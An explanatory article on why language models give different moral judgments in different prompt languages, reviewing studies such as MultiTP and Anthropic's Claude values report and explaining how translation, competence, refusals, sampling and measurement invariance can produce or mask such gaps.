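# Why Language Models Give Different Moral Answers in Different Languages, and How to Tell the Causes Apart

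## The language gap and its possible causes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in many languages and can answer in them, but their moral judgments sometimes differ between languages. A question about abortion, bribery or a family quarrel can get a mild answer in one language and a harsh one in another. One possible explanation is culture, since a model answering in Arabic may pick up the values of the people who wrote the Arabic text it learned from. Other explanations, such as a careless translation, often fit just as well, and anyone who runs or judges such a comparison has to rule them out before attributing the difference to culture.

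The *prompt language* is the language of the question given to the model. The *language gap* is the measured difference between a model's answers to the same questions in two prompt languages, whatever its cause.

### A small test from 2026

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested four models that were then new: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model was asked in four languages to score social topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 samples for each combination.

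When prompted in Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. The direction was broadly similar across models. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed comparatively stable. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese. Unlike the other models, Sonnet 4.6 scored almost everything at about 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

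The larger models also seemed to vary more across languages. The average standard deviation was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. But the author's significance test gave p = 0.12, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight.

This informal test was published in one person's forum post and was not peer reviewed. The author acknowledges that translation does not preserve meaning perfectly, that a single number oversimplifies a judgment, and that the test covers few topics and languages. The author also warns against reading the scores as proof that each language has its own coherent set of values. The test is still a good place to begin, because nearly every cause researchers have proposed could have produced some of its results.

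### How researchers put moral questions to a model

Larger studies mostly rely on one of three instruments: a psychological questionnaire, an opinion survey, or a set of dilemmas.

The questionnaire is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, now in its second version (MFQ-2). It has 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", and respondents rate how well each one fits them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity each get a score, which is the average of six ratings. Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the second version in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations who answered in their local languages. One good reason to replace the first version was that a study of its short form in 27 countries had found that patterns of answering differed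 too much for scores to be compared between countries. Such comparisons require *measurement invariance*, which means that an item measures the same thing in the same way in each language. Evidence of measurement invariance in human respondents does not carry over to language models, which may answer for different reasons.

The World Values Survey, which polls people about their values, began in 1981, has covered more than 120 societies and is repeated every five years, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* catalogue entry. One set of questions asks respondents to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether an action can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between. The actions include homosexuality, abortion, sex before marriage, divorce, taking a bribe and cheating on taxes, according to UC San Diego's *World Values Survey Wave 6 2010-2012* page. The first three are the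 topics whose scores fell under Arabic prompts in the forum test. A researcher can put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with those of human respondents. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never justified* (2025), for example, draws on survey data from 1984 to 2022. However, the forum scores cannot be compared directly with the survey's, because "justifiable" is a different question from "important and positive for society". The survey also samples countries, while languages such as Arabic and Spanish are spoken in many countries.

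In a forced-verdict dilemma, a model reads a short story and must choose one of a few fixed answers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model judged against the parents when it read the story in English and in their favor when it read the Chinese translation. Forced verdicts make such reversals easy to count, but they exaggerate the difference when a model is nearly undecided, because a slight shift can then reverse its answer.

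### An early study and the question it left open

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, used forced verdicts too. They put four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama2-70B-Chat in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They used Google's translations and checked the back-translations manually. Each model had to answer that the person in the story should act, that the person should not act, or that it could not decide. To control for the order of the options, the researchers ran all six orders five times each.

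On one dilemma, GPT-4 gave the opposite verdict from its English one in most of the other languages. On the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in every run in six languages, but in Hindi it gave its most common verdict only half the time.

The second half of the experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. The researchers added a rule to the prompt specifying which value should come first, and checked whether the model applied it. GPT-4 resolved 93.3% of the English cases correctly, 88.4% of the Spanish and 87.2% of the Russian, but only 62.7% of the Hindi. If a model misapplies an explicit rule in more than a third of the Hindi cases, the verdicts it gives in Hindi without the rule are weak evidence about the values of Hindi speakers.

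Agarwal and colleagues were similarly cautious, writing that the biases might reflect cultural differences or might be "simply an artifact of poor performance". They did see a hint that poor performance was not the whole explanation, because in all three models the pattern of bias in English resembled that in Spanish, and the pattern in Hindi resembled that in Chinese. The question is still relevant, although the models are long out of date.

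### One cause, several routes

In all of these studies, the experimenter changed the prompt language, and that change caused any gap larger than chance. How it affected the answers remains an open question.

Bilinguals often make more utilitarian choices in a foreign language than in their native one, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. The usual explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues recount, is that a foreign language weakens the emotional pull of the story. That explanation doesn't require bilinguals to hold a separate morality for each language. Labat et al. (2026) ask a similar question about models, whether a multilingual model resembles one polyglot with consistent answers or many monolingual models with different values. A gap between a model's answers in two languages is, by itself, compatible with either.

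*Cultural conditioning* is the explanation most people have in mind: the prompt language brings out values that are common in the training text of that language or among its speakers. These values can differ, since people who publish text online are not a representative sample of a population. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, objects that "culture" only names what needs explaining, and proposes more specifically that languages may carry traces of the institutions under which their speakers live. If so, verdicts on bribery and tax evasion should differ more between languages than verdicts on deceiving a friend, because the rightness of bribery and tax evasion depends partly on whether the state works.

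Powdthavee tested this on six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When the prompts named the institutional setting, the predicted pattern did not appear. When the prompts left it implicit, answers differed more between languages than they did on control dilemmas about private life (p = .007). The preregistered main comparison, between implicit and explicit wording, was not significant (p = .086). The evidence for the mechanism is therefore tentative. There is firmer support for the practical warning that a study using only explicit questions may miss a real cultural gap.

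Every other route counts as a *non-cultural language effect*. Translation is the most obvious example. Arabic has a fairly neutral term for homosexuality, built on the word for "same", and an older one that literally means "deviance". A translator who picks the older term makes the question harsher, and a lower score in reply would not be evidence about the values in Arabic text at large.

Poor competence in a language can also change a model's answers, even when the translation is perfect. The risk is greatest in a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training. The model may miss a negation, lose track of a long story or fall back on a default answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with moral judgments that native speakers had given in each of six languages, so translation could not explain the differences. Agreement,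 measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Cultural conditioning should bring a model close to Hindi speakers when the prompt is in Hindi, so poor command of Hindi seems a likelier explanation for the low Hindi score. The Hindi items may also have been harder.

Refusals distort a comparison by removing answers from it. If a model declines the most delicate questions in one language but answers them in the other, the two averages cover different questions. English is not a safe baseline, because The Argument, a magazine, found signs of more refusals in English and French when it asked AI models World Values Survey questions in several languages.

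Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the *reasoning language* often changes with the prompt language. The gap may then arise during this reasoning, even if the model understood the question identically in both languages. Models also do not always reason in the language they are told to use. Li and colleagues could not get Gemini-2.5-Flash or o4-mini to reason in Chinese at all.

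Developers also train their models to decline harmful requests and to express certain values, and this safety training may work better in some languages than in others. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, controlling for task, topic and the values users expressed. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, but does not yet know the cause. The study concerns tone and emphasis more than moral verdicts, but uneven training could affect verdicts too.

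The default explanation for a gap between languages is chance. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and even an average over 20 samples shifts a little when someone repeats the test. Across many topics, languages and models, some gaps will look large by luck. Repeating the test comes before the other checks, because a gap that disappears on repetition needs no other explanation.

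### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions. The row on cultural conditioning extends Powdthavee's reasoning about which items should get different answers in different languages, and the other rows follow from how each proposed cause would work.

| Explanation | Which items move | In which direction | In which languages | What would make the gap vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
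| Cultural conditioning | Items on which the two groups of speakers disagree | Towards the speakers' own answers | Those whose text carries distinctive values, in sufficient quantity | Different training text, or an instruction that overrides the values the language brings out; better translation will not do it |
| Translation | Items with a loaded or inexact word | Wherever that word leans | Any; the pattern changes with the translator | A second, independent translation that keeps the meaning |
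| Competence | Long stories, negations, abstract terms | Towards a default answer, the middle of the scale or inconsistency | Low-resource languages above all | Better command of the language, or removal of items the model misunderstands |
| Refusals | Sensitive topics | Towards whatever the remaining answers happen to favour | Any pair with unequal refusal rates | Equal refusal rates on the same items |
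| Reasoning language | Dilemmas that call for weighing | The same way whenever the model reasons in that language, whatever the prompt language | Those in which the model switches its reasoning | One fixed reasoning language for all prompts |
| Uneven safety training | Topics that the training covers | Away from the trained answer in the less trained language | Those with little safety data | Equally effective training in both languages |
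| Chance | Different items on each repetition | No stable direction | Any | More samples and repeated runs |

The rows overlap most in the column on languages. Translation, competence and safety training are all likely to be worst where text is scarce, so a large gap in Hindi or Swahili doesn't help tell these causes apart. The pattern across items is more informative. It can reveal a *level shift*, in which all judgments become harsher or milder, or a *priority shift*, in which different considerations come to count most. Li and colleagues found that most of their 13 models judged more leniently in Chinese than in English. That result alone could reflect a level shift, since a general tendency toward milder judgments in Chinese would produce it without changing which considerations count most.

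### Why two languages cannot settle it

Suppose a researcher measures a gap *D* on one item between English and Arabic. As a rough sketch,

*D = C + T + K + R + L + S + e*

where *C* is the contribution of cultural conditioning, *T* of translation, *K* of competence, *R* of refusals, *L* of the reasoning language and *S* of uneven safety training, and *e* is chance. The experiment yields *D* and nothing else. More samples shrink *e* and leave the other six terms as they were. A third language supplies another equation, along with a fresh set of unknowns. Even a gap of zero is ambiguous, because two contributions may cancel.

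The routes also interact, so their effects can't simply be added together. Powdthavee suspects that explicit words for corruption trigger the same trained answer in every language, which hides differences that the training text did carry. If safety training hid these differences thoroughly in English but poorly in Arabic, only the Arabic answers would show cultural conditioning, and the gap would result from both that conditioning and the uneven safety training.

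Argument alone can make some explanations of the Arabic scores in the forum test less likely, but it can't identify a single cause. The lower scores for homosexuality and higher scores for religion look like cultural conditioning. Weak competence in Arabic could produce the same pattern by pulling high and low scores toward the middle of the scale. The stable scores for democracy and free speech count against this explanation, because if they are high in English, as one would expect, weak competence should have lowered them too. Agreement between models makes chance less likely, but it does little to rule out a translation effect, because a slanted Arabic word in a shared prompt would push every model the same way. Safety training and the reasoning language also remain possible causes.

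The Chinese scores further complicate the cultural explanation. If Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey are less accepting of homosexuality than English-speaking ones, then cultural conditioning does not explain the Chinese scores on that item, although it seemed to explain the Arabic ones.

To separate the routes, an experiment has to change one while holding the others fixed. Comparing English prompts and reasoning with Chinese prompts and reasoning changes two things at once, so Li and colleagues added the mismatched pairs. This is a *crossed design*, which varies two factors independently and tests their combinations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) crossed prompt language with a *country label*, a statement that the user comes from a named country, and found that language effects ran in opposite directions for Claude and Gemini. The speakers' values alone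 cannot explain that difference, because they are the same for both models.

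## Making sure the gap is larger than chance and wording

A gap between languages needs explaining only if it is larger than the differences a model shows within a single language. Two equally good English versions of a moral question can get scores several points apart. If two English versions differ by five points, a five-point gap between English and Arabic may not be caused by the change of language.

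### Why answers vary within one language

Language models generate text by drawing each word, or part of a word, at random from weighted possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how much this randomness affects moral verdicts, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models judged each story three times at a fairly low temperature. Depending on the model, 4 to 13% of verdicts changed on repetition. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most consistent, and DeepSeek V3 was the least.

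Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but it can also make a model look more certain than it is. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards one verdict will then give that verdict every time.

Paraphrase is a separate source of variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model edit the stories while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would change if the model were given the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%. The second figure is probably the better guide for comparing languages, because a translation can easily change the narrator's tone or the story's formality while keeping all the facts.

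Models may also choose an option because of its place in the list. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) has models pick the morally worse of two situations, and it presents every pair in both orders to account for this. The size of the effect depends a lot on the task. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose substantially different options when the researchers reordered the list, although rewording the prompt usually changed nothing. But when Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues swapped the two options in trolley problems, 18 of their 19 models kept the same answer at least 94% of the time. A likely reason is that order has little effect on a choice as clear as whether to save a person or a cat.

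The answer format had the largest effect in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments. They varied whether the model explained itself before giving a verdict and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Agreement between these structured formats was only 67.6%. They also tried an open format, in which the model responded to the story and another model classified its advice. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict in all three formats. Some of that disagreement comes from the classification, since two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample of the open answers.

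Yes-or-no questions carry a similar risk, because a model may favor one of the words regardless of the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives the rule that a difference in values can't be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it. The usual remedy is to average over several formats and both answer orders, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does.

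A model may also use a numerical scale differently in each language. Suppose it scores honesty at 90 and cruelty at 10 in English, but 70 and 30 in Hindi because it uses only half the range there. It seems to value honesty less and cruelty more in Hindi, although its ranking is the same. Comparing how items rank in each language avoids this problem, but it also hides any shift of all scores up or down, which may be real. It helps to include a few items on which nobody expects disagreement, since a narrower scale will pull those scores towards the middle as well.

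### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher writes five English versions of a question about premarital sex, and an Arabic-speaking colleague independently writes five Arabic versions. They ask the model each version 100 times and average its scores, which range from 0 to 100. The English versions average 62, 58, 66, 60 and 64. The Arabic versions average 55, 61, 51, 57 and 56.

The English mean is 62 and the Arabic mean is 56, which gives a gap of 6. To judge it, the researcher needs the standard error, which estimates how much the gap would typically vary if other people wrote five new versions in each language. The variance between wordings is 10 in English and 13 in Arabic, so

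*SE = √(10/5 + 13/5) ≈ 2.1* and *t = 6/2.1 ≈ 2.8*.

With about eight degrees of freedom, a *t* at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time if the languages did not differ. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11. The gap is probably real, but it could be small or large.

Now suppose the researcher had used only one wording in each language. If repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 5 points, then 100 samples give each average a standard error of 0.5, and the gap a standard error of about 0.7. The result depends on which wordings the researcher happened to choose:

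| English score | Arabic score | Gap | Standard error | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 (one wording) | 55 (one wording) | 7 | 0.7, from resampling | 9.9 |
| 58 (one wording) | 61 (one wording) | −3 | 0.7, from resampling | −4.2 |
| 66 (one wording) | 51 (one wording) | 15 | 0.7, from resampling | 21.2 |
| 62 (mean of five) | 56 (mean of five) | 6 | 2.1, from variation between wordings | 2.8 |

Each of the single-wording comparisons looks decisive because its standard error is small, even the one that points the other way. But that standard error reflects only how much the result would vary if the model answered the same two sentences again, so it can't show whether the difference holds between the two languages. The 20 samples per combination in the 2026 forum test have the same limitation, because repeating a prompt measures only the variation from random sampling.

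A formula shows why more samples don't help. For one language, with *k* wordings and *n* samples of each, the squared standard error of the mean is

*(σ_w² + σ_s²/n) / k*,

where *σ_w* is the standard deviation between wordings and *σ_s* the standard deviation between repeated answers to one wording. Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. With one wording per language, the gap in the example has a real standard error of about 4.8, nearly seven times what resampling suggests. Twenty wordings with five samples each would bring it down to about 1.3, using a fifth as many model calls as the original five wordings with 100 samples each.

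If the colleague had instead translated the English versions one by one, the researcher should compare each version with its own translation. Taken in the order listed, the differences are 7, −3, 15, 3 and 8, with a standard error of about 3.0. The gap is still 6, but *t* falls to 2.0 with four degrees of freedom, so the result is too weak to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Pairing normally makes a test more sensitive, because a harsh wording tends to stay harsh in translation, but these invented scores happen to show the opposite pattern. The researcher has to choose the test based on the study's design, before anyone looks at the scores.

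Several recent papers separate the variation caused by sampling from the variation caused by wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling variation by running one wording with ten random seeds, and wording variation by running 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper records its sampling variation as undefined, since a model that always refuses would otherwise appear perfectly stable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) combines many samples with many wordings. It rewrites a scenario about insider trading in nine ways, changing features such as names, formatting and sentence structure, and draws 300 samples per model for each version. The paper also warns that a model which condemns insider trading in every version may just have learned to recognize this published scenario, which makes new scenarios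 safer to use than famous ones.

A statistically significant gap can still be tiny. When Powdthavee compared ratings across nine languages, the differences were highly significant (p < .001), but language explained less than 0.2% of the variance. Gaps on particular items may still be larger, because averaging over many dilemmas can hide them. A report should therefore give the size of each gap and its confidence interval, as well as the p-value. With many items, a single statistical model can estimate the variation between wordings, items and languages.

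### How stable are answers to value surveys?

Answers to survey questions are also sensitive to format. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 World Values Survey questions to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used a plain instruction, a prompt that began the model's answer, and a prompt with an unrelated example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels, so that "very important" became option D instead of option A, and replaced the letters with other symbols.

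Shen and colleagues read the answers in three ways: from the probability of the option's label, from the probability of the whole answer, and from text the model wrote. Answers changed considerably under all three, though the probability of the whole answer was usually the most stable measure. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones, but the researchers still recommend using several prompts for them. Averaging over prompt styles did not remove the effect of labels and their order, so a study has to vary those too.

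Shen and colleagues found that, when answer probabilities are read directly, some models give most of the probability to a label with a space in front of it, which they store as a different symbol from the same letter without the space. Looking up the wrong symbol could change more than half of the final answers. The study tested only English, but scripts and spacing differ between languages, so an error of this kind could easily be mistaken for a language gap.

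Shen and colleagues point out that a method can be perfectly stable and still uninformative, for example if it gives every option the same probability. So they checked whether a model's survey answers matched its ratings of concrete actions, such as taking an elderly parent into the home. Most correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3. A gap in survey answers may therefore be reproducible but still be weak evidence of what advice the model would give.

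Decisions in concrete scenarios may also be less sensitive to wording than questionnaire ratings. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five prompt variants for each task. Scores on a 40-item values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their mean, while decisions in scenarios varied by 2.5%. The comparison is rough because ratings and choices are different quantities. The paper also ran the scenarios at three temperatures with four models and found no significant difference in the values the models chose, which suggests that temperature mattered little for that task.

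### MultiTP: trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest studies so far, shows how hard it is to separate language from wording. Its dataset, MultiTP, builds on the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from 233 countries made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 short English scenarios based on that experiment and used Google Translate to cover 107 languages. Each scenario appears with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts.

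The scenarios measure six preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The score for each preference is the percentage of cases in which the model saves the first group. Jin and colleagues tested 19 models at temperature zero. To reduce refusals, they began the model's answer with the words "it should save".

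The study measured the distance between each model's six preferences and those of the human participants, where 0 is a perfect match and 2.45 is the maximum. Llama 3.1 70B was closest at 0.55. GPT-4o Mini was furthest at 1.45, largely because it tended to choose the same side every time where people were divided. The distance was almost unrelated to how many people speak a language, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.09. This is weak evidence that models do equally well in low-resource languages, because the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text is available.

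Preferences also varied between languages. In the paper, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to the lives of animals in one group of languages, which included Georgian, Filipino and Dutch, than in the others.

As a partial check on how much of this spread is due to wording, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of the opening sentence and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases. Pairs of paraphrases agreed 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jin and colleagues call the answers relatively consistent, but two paraphrases still led to different choices about one time in five, even though only the opening sentence had changed.

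If those changes were random, they would largely cancel out over 460 scenarios. However, all the scenarios in a language share one template, so a phrase that nudges the model towards saving the young would do so repeatedly, and its effect would count as part of the language gap. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. Jin and colleagues report how often paraphrases agreed, which can't be compared directly with the spread between languages. A direct test would calculate the six preferences separately for each paraphrase and see whether they differ less between paraphrases than between languages. Without that test, MultiTP shows that the answers to its prompts varied widely between languages, but not how much of that variation would remain if the prompts were reworded. The results also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

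### Matched prompts and real conversations

In all these experiments, the researcher chooses the question and asks it in every language, whereas real users choose their own questions. Anthropic studied real users' conversations in its July 2026 report on Claude, which covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. It sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, all about subjective tasks, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

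Anthropic took 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's answers and grouped them into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical technique reduced these marks to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution (a polished, confident result).

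Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. Besides being warmer in Hindi and Arabic, Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It leaned towards depth in English and brevity in Arabic. It was more inclined to admit its own errors in Dutch and leaned towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

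The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in values. The Decoder reports that this is 15% of the variation left after Anthropic's statistical controls. Language can account for only part of that 15%, because conversations in the same language also differ along the axes.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of these differences. With roughly 15,000 conversations per language, the standard error of a language's average position is about 0.01 standard deviations, if the conversations are independent. The bigger problem is that different people write to Claude in Hindi and in English, and a larger sample would not correct for this.

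Suppose Claude gives a warm answer to 40% of students and 20% of professionals, whatever the language. If 70% of the Hindi users are students and the rest are professionals, 34% of the Hindi answers will be warm. If 30% of the English users are students and the rest are professionals, 26% of the English answers will be warm. The gap is 8 percentage points, although language had no effect on any answer.

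Anthropic's controls for task, topic and users' values reduce this risk, but a student and a professional who both ask for feedback on a business plan may still write very different requests. Anthropic lists age, profession and region as possible influences it has yet to study, along with subtler differences in tone and style. Controlling for users' values can also hide part of the language's effect, for example if writing in Hindi leads people to express themselves more warmly and Claude responds in kind.

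The labels may also be biased. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned them, and it may not recognize warmth equally well in every language. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out remaining bias.

Besides uneven amounts of training data, Anthropic tentatively suggests two further causes: the kind of text available in each language (some may have more professional writing, for example) and different conversational norms. It also leaves open whether the variation is a fault, since speakers of a language may expect a warmer tone. The study is good evidence of what Claude's users encounter in different languages, but much weaker evidence that the language itself is responsible. A researcher could test this more directly by translating a sample of real requests into several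 languages and giving every version to the same model. The mix of users would then be the same in each language, although the result would depend on translation quality.

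## Checking that the translated items still ask the same question

A gap between languages that appears across several wordings may still come from translation, because a translator has to decide things the English text leaves open. Any of these decisions can make a moral question harsher or milder, or turn it into a different question.

### How translation changes the answers

The nearest equivalent of a moral word in another language may be stronger or weaker than the original. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how much the choice of word matters within a single language. They gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked about each story with several pairs of opposed terms, such as wrong/right and oppose/support. The story scores had a median correlation of 0.82 when the terms changed but the model and language stayed the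 same, and 0.72 when the model changed but the terms stayed the same. Changing the terms therefore altered the results only somewhat less than changing the model.

The closest translation of a word may also cover a different range of acts. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* predicts that Chinese, Spanish and British participants will find rude behavior equally uncivil, but that the Chinese will judge the rude person most immoral and the British least. If so, researchers could not tell from the ratings alone whether the Chinese word for "immoral" extends to bad manners or Chinese participants take manners more seriously.

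Grammar forces translators to make other choices. English "you" has no gender, but an Arabic translator normally has to pick a masculine or feminine form, so a question about leaving a spouse becomes a question to a husband or to a wife. German has an informal and a formal "you", so the question sounds as if it comes from a friend or from an official, depending on which one the translator uses.

The labels on a response scale can also change meaning in translation. *Semantics bias in cross-national comparative analyses* (Schnohr, Gobina and colleagues, 2016) examines a survey that asked 214,028 adolescents whether their health was excellent, good, fair or poor. The share who chose "fair" ranged from 3.1% in Macedonia to 19.9% in Latvia. When the researchers asked the national teams about the connotation of their word for "fair", 25 called it negative, 10 positive and 9 neutral. This doesn't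 prove that the wording caused the differences between countries, since adolescents' health may also differ.

*Predictors of Self-rated Health Status Among Texas Residents* cites a US survey in which a physician gave a rating of very good or excellent to almost half of the people interviewed in Spanish who had called their own health fair or poor. The paper attributes this to how far respondents had adapted to American culture, so the translated answer label may be only part of the reason. Moral judgments can't be checked against an outside rating like the physician's.

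A "yes" to a negative question can mean different things in different languages. Asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", an English speaker who says yes usually means that it was wrong, but in Chinese a yes can mean that it was not wrong. For questions of this form, Huang and colleagues found that the models' yes or no followed the English convention in 97% of English replies but only 21% of Chinese ones. Across all six languages and several kinds of negative question, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. The judgments in the full sentences were still nearly the same as for plain questions. A researcher who counted only the yeses could therefore report a large gap between English and Chinese where the models' judgments agreed. It is safer to avoid negative questions or to score the whole sentence.

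### Three levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists look for such problems by modeling each answer as the product of an underlying attitude. For item *i*,

*x_i = τ_i + λ_i η + ε_i*,

where *η* is the attitude, such as concern for purity, and *ε_i* is noise. The loading *λ_i* is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The intercept *τ_i* is the answer to expect when *η* is zero. Measurement invariance comes in three levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one above it in the table.

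| Level | What must be the same in both languages | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which items belong to which attitude | Whether the questionnaire picks out the same attitudes, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How attitudes relate to each other or to something else, for example whether concern for purity rises equally fast with religiosity |
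| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

A language gap is a difference between averages, so measuring it requires scalar invariance. Suppose a harsh translation lowers an item's intercept from 3.0 to 2.4 but doesn't change its loading. The item then passes the metric test, but two respondents with identical attitudes, one in each language, will still differ by 0.6 points. Papers also label the levels differently, with "weak" invariance usually meaning the metric level but sometimes the configural one.

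Moral questionnaires often fail to reach scalar invariance even with human respondents. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* compared health professionals in California, urban France and urban China, and established only configural invariance. Translation may not be the only reason, because all the Californians answered online, while some of the others answered on paper. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch translation of the short Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 1,496 students, and the answers did not fit the five foundations it is meant to measure. The newer MFQ-2 still had no validated German version in March 2026, when Musa, Müller and Hopp published *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, a plan to develop one with about 1,200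 respondents.

Applying these tests to a language model is harder, because they need many respondents whose attitudes differ. If one model answers a thousand times, the variation is more like one person's random errors than differences in attitude among a thousand people. A researcher can treat many models as the respondents, but models trained on similar text are hardly independent. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) makes a more modest comparison, subtracting each model's English score on an item from its Chinese score on the same item. It does not present the result as a conventional test, because the method does not adjust for an underlying trait.

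### How one faulty item can produce the whole gap

*Differential item functioning* means that respondents with the same underlying attitude answer an item differently because they belong to different groups, such as speakers of different languages. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model ten statements about respect for authority, in English and Korean, and records its agreement from 0 to 100. In item 10, the Korean version uses a word closer to "submit to" than "respect".

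| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 62 | 55 | 48 | 81 | 66 | 59 | 73 | 46 | 60 | 62 |
| Korean | 71 | 60 | 55 | 49 | 80 | 68 | 59 | 72 | 46 | 20 | 58 |

Item 10 alone makes the model seem to respect authority less in Korean. Without it, both means are 62.2. The median difference between the languages is zero. If the researcher treats the ten items as a sample of possible items, the gap of 4 between the means has a standard error of about 4, so it is no evidence of a general difference. As with wordings, asking the same ten items more often does little to reduce that error. Any report of a language gap should therefore include the differences for each item.

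Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for faulty items in two translated tests, using about 100 models as respondents. One test consists of school mathematics problems and the other of exam questions from many subjects. Dhar and colleagues modeled the probability of a correct answer as

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))*,

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* the item's difficulty. They estimated the difficulties separately in each language, then took the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors. After lining up the anchors with their English versions, they tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

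On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the exam items shifted significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, 69% of the exam items did. Among the items that shifted significantly, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected by awkward translations. But Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty was less consistent across languages in non-scientific subjects than in scientific ones, which suggests that moral questions may also be prone to shifts in translation.

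Anchors can't reveal a fault that all the items share, which matters for moral scales. The method only finds items that behave differently from the rest of the questionnaire. If a translated label lowers every answer by five points, it lowers the anchors by five points too, and no item stands out.

### Procedures for checking a translation

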